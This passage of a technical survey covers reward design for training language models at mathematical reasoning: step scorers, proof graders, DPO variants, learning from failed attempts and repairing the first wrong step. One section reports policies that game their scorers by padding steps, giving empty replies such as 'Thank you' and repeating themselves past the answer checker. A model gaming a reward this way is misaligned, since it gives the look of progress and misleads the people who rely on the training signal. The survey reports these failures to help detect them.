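$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much for the same error. Learning from step rewards also requires coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$. They suggest that any gap seen in practice comes from the algorithms.

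The theorem guarantees accurate totals for a whole policy, but it doesn't guarantee that $\hat r$ identifies each faulty step, because errors of opposite sign can cancel. It is stated in terms of the number of rollouts and doesn't limit the computation needed to search $\mathcal{R}$. It also takes the coverage of the data as given. If a successful method appears in one rollout in a thousand and the target policy uses it half the time, $C$ is at least 500. If the method never appears in the data, the bound is infinite.

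The assumption is especially demanding for language models. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same situation, which lets the learner separate what happened before it from what happened after. A language model's situation is the entire text so far, so two differently worded solutions never share a situation again, even if both reach the point where 81 pens are left. Jia and colleagues note that coverage of single steps then essentially becomes coverage of whole rollouts. Suppose a target policy makes a certain choice twice as often as the old policy at each of 20 steps. The ratio between the two policies' probabilities can stay near 2 if situations merge, but it reaches about a million for whole texts. In the general theory, the guarantee for step labels also depends on this coefficient, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee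 may be too weak to use for either.

Two later results show where the equivalence fails. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learners that collect their own data can need exponentially more data with outcome feedback than with step feedback. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) drops the assumption that the outcome is a sum of step rewards. If the outcome is a success only when every step succeeds, as in a proof, the data requirement can be exponential even when the data covers single steps well.

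The theoretical argument for VPPO also concerns exploration. In a simplified tree of reasoning steps with $H$ levels and few correct paths, the paper shows that learning from outcomes takes at least about $2^H/H$ samples, while rewarding correct openings takes about $H$. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 samples versus 20, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result does not contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because that theorem assumes the useful rollouts have already been found.

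### Proofs, which have no answer key

A program can check that the answer to the pen problem is 243 dollars, but a proof has no final answer to compare. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a grader (called a verifier in the paper) to read a proof and write an analysis of its faults. The grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Its training starts with a set of proofs graded by human experts. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided the analysis has the required format.

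With this reward, the grader could get full credit for giving a bad proof a 0 even if it reported a nonexistent error and missed the real one. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in grading accuracy. Because the meta-verifier supplied those ratings, they are weaker evidence than an independent check by experts would be.

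The policy then learns to write a proof and an assessment of that proof. The proof's grade makes up 76% of the reward and the quality of the assessment the other 24%, so the policy earns more reward by admitting a known flaw than by claiming that the proof is complete. To keep the grader useful as proofs got harder, the team sampled many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier confirm the reported faults. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels fully replaced human ones.

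Using a large amount of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. This is the strongest evidence against DeepSeek's earlier verdict, because it shows a learned judge of reasoning working as a reward at scale. But the grader differs from the step scorers that DeepSeek rejected. It reads the entire proof and gives one grade, so the policy's update still doesn't distinguish between steps. It does solve the problem of attempt B, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong.

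### Agents that use a computer

Step rewards are also attractive for agents that carry out tasks by clicking and typing, because running each attempt to the end is slow. *PRO-CUA* (2026) first runs the agent and records the screens it encounters. For each recorded situation, the agent then generates several possible actions, each with its reasoning. A PRM receives the task, the earlier actions, the proposed action and an annotated screenshot. It generates a short analysis and a verdict on whether the action advances the task, which gives a reward of 1 or 0.

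All the proposals start from the same screen, so differences in reward come from the action rather than luck in earlier steps. In the pen problem, this would mean comparing 96−15=81 with 96−15=71. But the agent never carries out the proposed actions during this stage, so the scorer must predict their effects from a picture. If a button looks right but opens an error page, nothing in that round of training reveals the mistake.

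### Signs that the policy is exploiting the scorer

The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the scorer's reward rises while accuracy on problems with known answers falls. This happened at step 270 of PURE's scorer-only run. The team noticed because they also recorded the answer-based reward, though they didn't train on it. From the scorer's reward alone, the run would have appeared to be improving. The other signs are in the length and form of the solutions.

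| Sign in the training logs | What the policy is doing | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| More and more steps per solution | Splitting steps or adding trivial ones | *ScalePRM*; the first version of VPPO |
| Plans with no solution | Writing only the kind of step that scores well | PURE with summed rewards |
| One very long step | Avoiding a cost per step | PURE with a step-level baseline |
| Empty or irrelevant replies | Stopping before it can make a mistake | PURE with the scorer alone |
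| Correct answers that reach the length limit | Repeating itself | PURE with doubled step rewards |

The single long step came from a flaw in the baseline, which subtracted the group's average reward per step from every step. If that average is 0.3, a rollout that earns 0.9 over three steps is left with 0, while one that earns 0.9 in a single step is left with 0.6. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens.

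The empty replies are harder to prevent. The policy learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". Such a line contains no error, and a scorer that processes text from left to right can't take into account that no solution will follow. Adding answer-based rewards for some problems removed the incentive to reply this way.

Checking solutions against known answers doesn't catch every failure either. In the run with doubled step rewards, long, repetitive solutions with correct answers first appeared at training step 361, and accuracy collapsed by step 365. The answer checker had accepted these solutions, and the scorer's training data had no examples of such repetition. Giving repetitive solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps, so evaluating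 only those checkpoints could have missed the whole decline.

Some of these failures may be predictable before training starts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task about access permissions in which a program, the exact verifier, can work out every valid reason for a decision across 124,416 situations. They weakened this verifier in seven ways, for instance by checking only the outcome, using an outdated policy or substituting a language model as judge, and trained models against each version while the exact verifier recorded the true reward. An audit of the weakened verifier's errors, combined with a short trial run to see how often its reward reached the maximum, predicted which kind of failure would follow. In ordinary mathematics or programming, nobody has an exact verifier for every step, so a similar audit would need a set of solutions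 with trusted step labels.

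## Learning from failed attempts that keep their mistakes

A failed attempt can be useful training data even if nobody scores its steps. Training can make the model less likely to produce it, compare it with a correct attempt, add a correction after the mistake, or treat it as if it were right. If the attempt contains the mistake 96−15=71, all four methods keep that line in the training text. They differ in whether the correct line, 96−15=81, also appears and in whether training makes the mistake more or less likely.

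### Where the removed probability goes

A penalty on 71 doesn't specify a replacement, but the probability it loses has to go somewhere. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, worked out where. A language model gives each possible next token $v$ a raw score $z_v$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_v$. If the policy samples token $y$ in an attempt that earns a reward of −1, the update changes the scores in proportion to

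$$\Delta z_y \propto -\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto \pi_y\,\pi_v \quad (v \neq y)$$

Suppose the policy is about to complete "96−15=" in attempt A, and each number is a single token.

| Next number | Probability | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 71 (sampled) | 0.50 | −0.250 |
| 81 | 0.30 | +0.150 |
| 91 | 0.15 | +0.075 |
| 111 | 0.05 | +0.025 |

The correct number gets the largest increase, but only because it was already the most probable alternative under the policy. If 81 had a probability of 0.001 and 91 had 0.449, the changes would be +0.0005 and +0.22, and the update would mostly raise the probability of 91, another wrong answer.

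The formula also shows how much a penalty harms correct steps in a failed attempt. If the policy writes 96 after "12×8=" with probability 0.99, the score for 96 changes by only −0.0099, a twenty-fifth of the change for 71, so the penalty barely affects routine steps. But the score for a correct step that the policy writes only half the time changes by −0.25, the same as for the mistake, and in a hard problem that step may be the idea that makes a solution possible.

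The penalty can also affect text in correct attempts. The policy uses the same parameters to predict "×3" after 71 and after 81, so making it less likely in the failed attempt tends to make it less likely in the correct one too.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 MATH training problems with eight rollouts per problem. One run used only the correct rollouts, each with a reward of +1, and another used only the failed ones, each with −1. Because the rewards are fixed, a problem on which every attempt fails still contributes to training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

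| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failed attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone came within a point of GRPO at pass@1. It also kept pass@256 at the base model's level on MATH, while training on successes lowered it by almost six points. Rewarding a correct attempt takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct solutions, so the policy's answers become less varied. Penalizing a wrong attempt spreads probability over the alternatives, and the penalty stops having an effect once the policy no longer makes the mistake. The AIME results are less reliable because the contest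 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point lead over GRPO at pass@256 amounts to one problem.

A second experiment suggests where the gains come from. The team trained Qwen3-4B in its non-reasoning mode, in which it answers without a long stretch of reasoning first. Training on failures raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches in its reasoning mode, while training on successes brought no improvement. The ability was evidently already in the model, and suppressing bad answers was enough to bring it out. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe the penalty as refining existing knowledge rather than adding new behavior. They tested only Qwen models, which start out strong in mathematics, and the penalty has little to promote in a model that rarely generates the right step.

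### Pairs of whole attempts

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. For a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

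where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the policy before this stage of training and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Suppose the preferred text is a correct solution to the pen problem and the rejected text is attempt A. If both begin with exactly the same tokens, the terms for those tokens cancel and the shared opening is safe. If the correct solution instead begins "There are 12×8=96 pens", nothing cancels, and the correct product in attempt A loses probability along with the mistake.

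Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that DPO on ordinary pairs of this kind did no better than SFT. Adjusting $\beta$ did not fully prevent a loss of accuracy. Pairing solutions that differed as much as possible in wording helped somewhat, but choosing where to cut the failed attempt helped more.

The paper's title also claims an eight-fold gain in efficiency. The team had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems like those in GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on them. They compared three ways of using the same problems.

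| Training | Data | Equivalent amount of SFT data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Solutions from the two large models | 1× |
| SFT on the model's own successes | Up to four correct solutions per problem, from 100 samples | 2× |
| Per-step DPO | The model's own failures, cut off at a critical step | 8× |

The last row means that per-step DPO matched the accuracy SFT would reach with eight times as many synthetic problems. Training on the model's own correct solutions, without any failed attempts, gives about a twofold gain in data efficiency. The problem count also excludes the compute needed to sample failures and continue them from every step to find the critical one.

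Training on eight times as much data also reduces errors only modestly. Setlur and colleagues found that the error rate under SFT fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic examples. By these formulas, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and about 10% on MATH.

To find the critical step, the method estimates the chance that at least one of five continuations succeeds after each step, and picks the first step where this chance is lowest. In attempt A, single-try chances of 0.875, 0.125 and 0 become 1.00, 0.49 and 0 with five tries, so the method picks the valid multiplication 71×3=213 instead of the wrong subtraction. The rejected text runs from the beginning through the chosen step, so it includes both the subtraction and the correct product, which avoids being penalized only if the preferred solution opens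 with the same words. The method therefore only roughly approximates crediting individual steps, but it was accurate enough to improve the results.

### Contrasting two steps after the same opening

The cleaner version compares single steps. Both steps follow the same opening $p$, which serves only as context and receives no update of its own:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+ \mid x, p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^- \mid x, p)}\right)$$

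Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) used this loss in *Step-DPO*. For step 2 of attempt A, $p$ is 12×8=96, the preferred step $s^+$ is 96−15=81 and the rejected step $s^-$ is 96−15=71. With $\beta=0.5$, the loss takes the following values.

| Policy | Probability of 81 | Probability of 71 | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| After a useful update | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
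| After a harmful update | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The two updates have the same loss because the loss depends only on how the ratio between the two probabilities has changed. In both cases, the probability of 81 relative to 71 has grown fivefold. In the last row, however, the policy is half as likely as before to write the correct step. Contrasting steps protects the shared opening but doesn't guarantee that the preferred step becomes more probable.

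Setlur and colleagues connected step pairs to ordinary reinforcement learning. They proved that, if the preferred steps are sampled according to how much progress they make, the best policy under this loss is the same as under a weighted form of SFT, where a step with progress $A$ gets the coefficient $e^{A/\beta}$. The progress values for attempt A were +0.125, −0.75 and −0.125. With $\beta=0.5$, these give coefficients of 1.28, 0.22 and 0.78, so the correct product counts almost six times as much as the wrong subtraction.

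*Step-DPO* builds preference pairs by finding the first error in a failed solution, keeping the steps before it, and sampling new continuations from the model until one reaches the right answer. Methods that replace the wrong step sample in the same way, but *Step-DPO* keeps that step in the data as the rejected half of the pair. Lai and colleagues preferred the model's own steps to ones written by people or GPT-4 because they were more effective in training. With about 10,000 pairs, they report gains of nearly 3% on MATH for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

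The choice of wrong step also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses are much more informative than random wrong answers. For example, 96−15=71 is a near miss, while a rejected step such as 96−15=4 would add little because the policy hardly ever writes it. The paper builds on this finding by training a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

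A wrong step can contain many correct tokens. In "96−15=71", only the last number is wrong. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, observed that an attempt often fails because of a few wrong tokens, and that the model succeeds more often if it has to choose a different token at that point. Testing every token by sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, so they fine-tuned one copy of the model on correct attempts and another on failed ones, then compared the probabilities the two copies gave each token. In attempt A, both copies might give 96 a probability of 0.98, while the copy trained on correct attempts might give 71 a probability of 0.2 and the other copy 0.7. The method uses this difference to concentrate the DPO penalty on tokens like 71.

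The comparison works because failed attempts also contain many correct steps, which both copies learn and which therefore largely cancel out. But the comparison doesn't measure correctness directly. If failed attempts tend to be longer or more hesitant, harmless words typical of such attempts could also receive a large penalty. Lin and colleagues report better accuracy than with ordinary DPO on GSM8K and MATH500.

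### Adding a correction after the mistake

A training text can also contain a mistake followed by its correction. The main risk is that the model learns to make the mistake as well as to correct it. Three methods handle this risk differently.

*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023) puts the mistake in the prompt. Its method, LEMA, collects wrong solutions from several models and asks GPT-4 to identify the faulty step, explain the fault and finish the solution correctly. It keeps the corrections that reach the right final answer. For attempt A, the prompt would contain the question and all three lines, and the target text would explain that 96−15 is 81 and continue to 243. The loss covers only the target text, so training doesn't directly raise the probability of the mistaken 71.

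LEMA mixes these corrections with ordinary worked solutions. At test time the model solves each problem without correcting anything. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 25.0% on MATH. When both training sets had 5.8 million tokens, the GSM8K lead shrank to 1.4 points. With equal numbers of examples, LEMA helped all but the smallest of five models. Each result comes from the best of many saved checkpoints, but the averages over the best three show similar gains.

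Compared with models trained only on worked solutions, the trained models also gave wrong solutions a lower probability relative to correct ones. The explanations and corrected solutions were both important, but leaving out the position of the faulty step made little difference. The method needs a strong corrector. An and colleagues rated 46 of 50 GPT-4 corrections good or excellent, but rated nearly half of 20 GPT-3.5 Turbo corrections poor. GPT-4 produced a correction with the right answer for only 8% of its own failures on MATH, so the method works less well for a model at the limit of its abilities.

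In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) left the mistake in the solution. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated, grade-school-style problems. In the "retry" data, a solution sometimes starts to calculate a quantity before the numbers it depends on are known. A marker then signals that it is going back, and the correct step follows. A solution to the pen problem might start calculating the money taken in, then go back and first work out how many pens are left.

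Models trained on retry data solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free data. The loss included the wrong steps, and leaving them out proved unnecessary. Even when the data contained many mistakes, the models rarely repeated them, probably because the mistakes varied. If the correct next step follows 60% of the time and ten different mistakes each follow 4% of the time, a model that always writes the most likely step will choose the correct one. However, a model that samples from the full distribution would still make a mistake 40% of the time, and a single mistake could become the most likely step if it were common enough.

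Models did not gain the same benefit when retry data came in only later, through fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Similarly, when An and colleagues expanded their correction data, accuracy rose considerably with full fine-tuning but only slightly with parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Learning to correct mistakes seems to require larger changes to a model than learning a new answer format does.

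*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that trains a policy to correct its own mistakes. The policy answers a problem, receives an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. Fine-tuning on recorded corrections had worked poorly, partly because the trained policy made different mistakes from the recorded ones. SCoRe therefore samples both attempts from the current policy. Its first stage rewards the second attempt while a KL penalty keeps the first close to the original model's answer. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a progress bonus proportional to $r_2 - r_1$, the second attempt's reward minus the first's.

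Such a bonus could encourage the model to make a deliberately bad first attempt, but this did not happen in the reported run. On MATH, revising lowered the original Gemini model's accuracy from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After SCoRe, revising raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

| Method | Where the mistake stands | Does the loss cover the mistake? | More mistakes afterwards? |
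|---|---|---|---|
| LEMA | In the prompt | No | No, accuracy rose |
| Retry data | Inside the solution | Yes, as text to imitate | Seldom, if the mistakes are varied |
| SCoRe | In the policy's first attempt | Yes, weighted by reward | No, first attempts improved |

### Wrong solutions as if they were right

The last approach is to fine-tune on the failed attempt with its mistake left in. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that this can improve the model, which is surprising because fine-tuning on attempt A makes 96, 71 and 213 all more likely.

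*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of solution as training data: human-written ones, correct ones from a stronger model, and wrong ones from that kind of model. On MATH, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached up to 23% with model-written solutions, compared with 17% and 19% with human-written ones. Wrong solutions by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model helped more than the human ones, and in one comparison more than the same model's correct ones. However, the baseline was low, since the two base models already got 17% and 19% when prompted with four worked examples.

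In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the largest effect on subjects outside the training data. They had Qwen3-8B solve many mathematics problems and trained student models on about 3,600 solutions with either right or wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The general tests are MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover many academic subjects, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

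| Student | Mathematics, trained on right answers | Mathematics, trained on wrong answers | General, trained on right answers | General, trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

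In mathematics, training on correct solutions is not consistently better or worse than training on wrong ones. On the general tests, models trained on wrong solutions score 10 to 15 points higher, partly because training on correct solutions made the models worse. Llama's MMLU score fell from 66.5 to 42.0 after training on correct solutions, but only to 62.1 after training on wrong ones.

The effect was much weaker in the other direction. After training on MMLU questions, student models trained on wrong solutions scored 2 points higher in mathematics on average, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did not benefit. All four Qwen models did worse on the general tests, by 2 to 5 points. Wrong solutions are therefore not a good replacement for right ones in the subject a model is supposed to learn.

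A mixture of both kinds did about as well as wrong solutions alone on the general tests, with 65.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Tian and colleagues improved on the plain mixture by giving more weight to solutions that the student was slow to learn. If the loss on a solution fell by $\Delta$ since the previous pass through the data, its weight is

$$w = \alpha\big(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big)$$

With $\beta=12$, a solution that made no progress gets a weight of $0.5\alpha$, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets $0.23\alpha$. This weighting raised average accuracy for all five student models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points in mathematics and 0.4 to 2.0 points on the general tests. The weight doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, although wrong solutions tend to get more weight early in training.

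### Why wrong solutions can help

One explanation is that most steps in a wrong solution are correct. If ten failed attempts at the pen problem all contain 12×8=96 and then make ten different mistakes, fine-tuning reinforces the correct product ten times and each mistake only once. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation. Havrilla and Iyer found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations in their training data but are sensitive to even a few logical errors that spoil every later step.

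Setlur and colleagues showed that the quality of the steps does matter. They took solutions with right answers and inserted steps that usually lead to wrong answers. A model trained on these altered solutions did worse than the model that had supplied the originals, although every final answer in the training data was still correct. The effect of a wrong ending is clearest in Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Chandra and colleagues trained three student models on either right or wrong solutions, in equal numbers and from the same 27-billion-parameter model. The wrong solutions raised the students' scores from almost zero to between 16% and 21%, and the right ones raised them to between 34% and 38%.

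Another explanation is that the model learns the structure of an argument more than its content. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. Training on long solutions with wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. This supports the idea that coherent steps are useful even when they lead to a wrong answer.

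It is less clear which structure is useful. Tian and colleagues credit the variety of the mistakes, which they say discourages shortcuts and encourages exploration. Their student models used words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often after training on wrong solutions. But more exploration in the training text is evidently not always better. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that removing DeepSeek-R1 solutions that frequently branched into alternatives raised accuracy by 3.6% on average over five benchmarks.

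The evidence for variety also has a weakness. A language model sorted the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions into nine categories of error and put 2,599 of them (71%) in one named "Evaluation System". It classified only 27 as calculation errors and 195 as logical errors. If the category name is accurate, many of these solutions may have failed because of how the answer was judged rather than how the model reasoned. The two training sets may also differ in problem difficulty and solution length, even though the researchers removed very long solutions from both.

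The third explanation is that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Chandra and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the human solutions, which changed the style but kept the content, and the students improved. Setlur and colleagues found the same advantage using only correct solutions. With one solution per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model scored more than one percentage point higher after training on solutions by a fine-tuned copy of itself than after training on those by GPT-4 and Gemini. Closeness explains why model-written solutions can outperform human ones, but not the Countdown results, because the right and wrong solutions there came from the same model.

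A low training loss, a common sign of closeness, is not a reliable guide either. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* reports that students trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions reached a much lower loss than students trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but did worse on reasoning benchmarks.

Other results contradict the general claim that mistakes are harmless. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that low-quality solutions broadly hurt performance on other subjects, while verified long solutions consistently help. They also found that performance on other subjects can fall early in training and recover later, so a short run can make correct solutions look worse than they are. That probably doesn't explain the results of Tian and colleagues, who trained for 20 passes through the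 data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on right answers, its MMLU score was 61% after both five and twenty passes.

The disagreement may be partly due to whose mistakes the model learns from. Setlur and colleagues rejected plain fine-tuning on a model's own failures because it would encourage more errors. If the policy already writes 71 half the time, training on attempt A makes that error more likely and teaches little, since the policy can already produce the correct product. In the two studies that found benefits, the wrong solutions came mostly from models that reasoned better than the students, so even a failed attempt could contain steps the student would not have found. Both studies judged the students by their final answers, so it is unclear how many of the specific mistakes the students also learned.

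## Replacing the first wrong step

Repairing attempt A means keeping its correct opening, 12×8=96, and putting 96−15=81 in place of the faulty subtraction, so the mistake never appears in the training text. The usual procedure is:

1. Sample a rollout from the policy and check its final answer. Go on only if the answer is wrong.
2. Find the first error.
3. Write one step to replace it, usually with the help of a reference solution.
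4. Discard the wrong step and the whole suffix.
5. Let the policy continue from the replacement several times.
6. Keep the repair only if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
7. Train the policy on the remaining repairs, giving it the problem but not the reference solution.

Because the policy writes a new ending, the replacement doesn't have to fit the old one, as it would in a minimal edit.

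### Why the first error

Replacing 71×3=213 in attempt A would achieve little, because the number of pens would still be wrong. Yang and colleagues, who developed Intervention Training (InT), give two reasons for choosing the first error. The attempt can't become correct while that error remains, and later errors often result from it, so they tend to disappear once the policy takes a different path.

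InT counts a factual mistake or logical fallacy as an error only if it disrupts the current line of reasoning and the attempt never corrects or disputes it later. If attempt A had continued with "wait, 96−15 is 81", the subtraction would not count. Labeling in PRM800K stops at the first mistake even if the solution recovers from it.

Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in failed attempts at hard mathematics problems, and found that most first errors came after the 50th step. The paper gives the share as more than 60% in one place and over 70% in another. Late errors limit the usefulness of hints taken from the opening of a reference solution, which can't address a mistake 100 steps later. A hint long enough to reach that point would give away much of the solution.

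The opposite approach leaves the bad opening in place. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts training rollouts partway through failed attempts, so that the policy learns to recover from misleading reasoning. To test recovery, it cuts off wrong answers to 131 MATH500 questions at 10% to 90% of their length and samples 32 continuations from each cut, measuring how accuracy declines as more of the wrong answer is kept. This training requires a policy that sometimes recovers without help, while repair is meant for problems on which the policy almost never does.

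### How a model repairs its own attempt

In the main InT experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, repaired its own failed attempts. For each one, it received the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, which the prompt presented as a student's work. It checked every step, reported the first uncorrected error and wrote a replacement step in the student's voice.

A model can often replace the first wrong step in an attempt at a problem it can't solve, because comparing an attempt with a correct solution is easier than finding the solution. No stronger model wrote the repairs, but the method relied on Gemini for reference solutions to problems that lacked them.

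The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while a full rollout averages almost 7,000. It must not state the final answer, but the prompt calls for a sketch of the next steps toward the solution, so the replacement can be closer to a hint than to a corrected step.

### Whether the replacement helps

Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on 334 Omni-MATH problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They report results for 32 continuations from several starting points.

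| Starting point | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 40 | 0.0984% |
| Correct opening | 31 | 0.0726% |
| Correct opening and original wrong step | 29 | 0.0713% |
| Correct opening and replacement, written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Correct opening and replacement, written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, with replacements by Qwen3-4B | 73 | 2.65% |
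| The same, with replacements by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 101 | 2.87% |

Replacing the wrong step raised the success rate about 22-fold, from 0.0713% to 1.56%. Deleting it made almost no difference, evidently because the policy couldn't find the right next step by itself. The policy also rarely wrote a useful step without the reference solution. Qwen3-4B, a model built more for reasoning than for following instructions, sometimes began solving the problem itself or left out the required tags. Its replacements led to correct solutions on fewer problems but had a higher average success rate.

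The two columns of the table are inconsistent. If 29 of 334 problems had at least one success in 32 continuations, the success rate must be at least 0.27%, almost four times the reported 0.0713%. The reported rate would be possible with 128 continuations per problem. In that case, the baselines had more attempts per problem than the repairs, so the counts of solved problems understate the benefit of the repairs. If the reported rate is wrong instead, the improvement is at most about sixfold. The repairs help in either case, but the reported 22-fold improvement is uncertain.

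The results are also relevant to whether a correct opening is worth keeping. Liu and colleagues had found that keeping one can help on contest problems, but they generated many more continuations of those openings than fresh attempts.

In the InT test, which nominally allowed the same number of attempts for both, the policy solved fewer problems from a correct opening than from scratch. An earlier InT experiment found the opposite, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 235 problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The model solved 98 of them when it sampled again from scratch, 120 when it continued from a correct opening, and 145 when Gemini 2.5 Pro also supplied a replacement step. A correct opening may therefore be enough when the policy can produce the next step itself.

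### Which part of the repair to train on

InT trains on the correct opening and the replacement. If $y_{t^*}$ is the first wrong step and $\tilde y_{t^*}$ is its replacement, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t<t^*} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_{t^*} \mid x, y_{<t^*})$$

where $t$ counts steps. Every token of the opening and the replacement gets a coefficient of 1, and the discarded text plays no part. For attempt A, training raises the probability of 81 after "96−15=", and 71 becomes less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one.

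Yang and colleagues compared this choice with three alternatives on 235 problems.

| Training text | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and replacement, with the success filter | 202 | 7.71% |
| Opening and replacement, without the filter | 196 | 5.06% |
| Replacement only | 162 | 2.87% |
| Opening, replacement and suffix | 111 | 2.31% |

They explain that the opening is valuable because a policy trained only on the replacement may begin the problem differently at test time, make other mistakes and never reach the point where the replacement applies. Collecting repairs for every possible opening would be impractical.

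In their view, the suffix does harm because imitating one successful continuation narrows the range of solutions the policy explores in later reinforcement learning. This fits the drop in solved problems, but narrowing alone doesn't explain why the average success rate also fell by 70%. A continuation can also contain faulty steps and still reach the right answer, and training on it would reinforce those steps. The ablation doesn't separate these two explanations.

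It is also unclear how far the ablation applies to self-written repairs, because the paper doesn't name the model. The number and source of the problems match those in the earlier experiment, where Gemini wrote the repairs for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The success filter added only six solved problems but raised the average success rate by about half. It also accounts for much of the sampling, since checking about 4,000 repairs with 32 continuations each takes about 130,000 continuations. This weakens the paper's claim that InT avoids the compute needed for branching rollouts, although a version without the filter would avoid most of that compute.

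### Results after reinforcement learning

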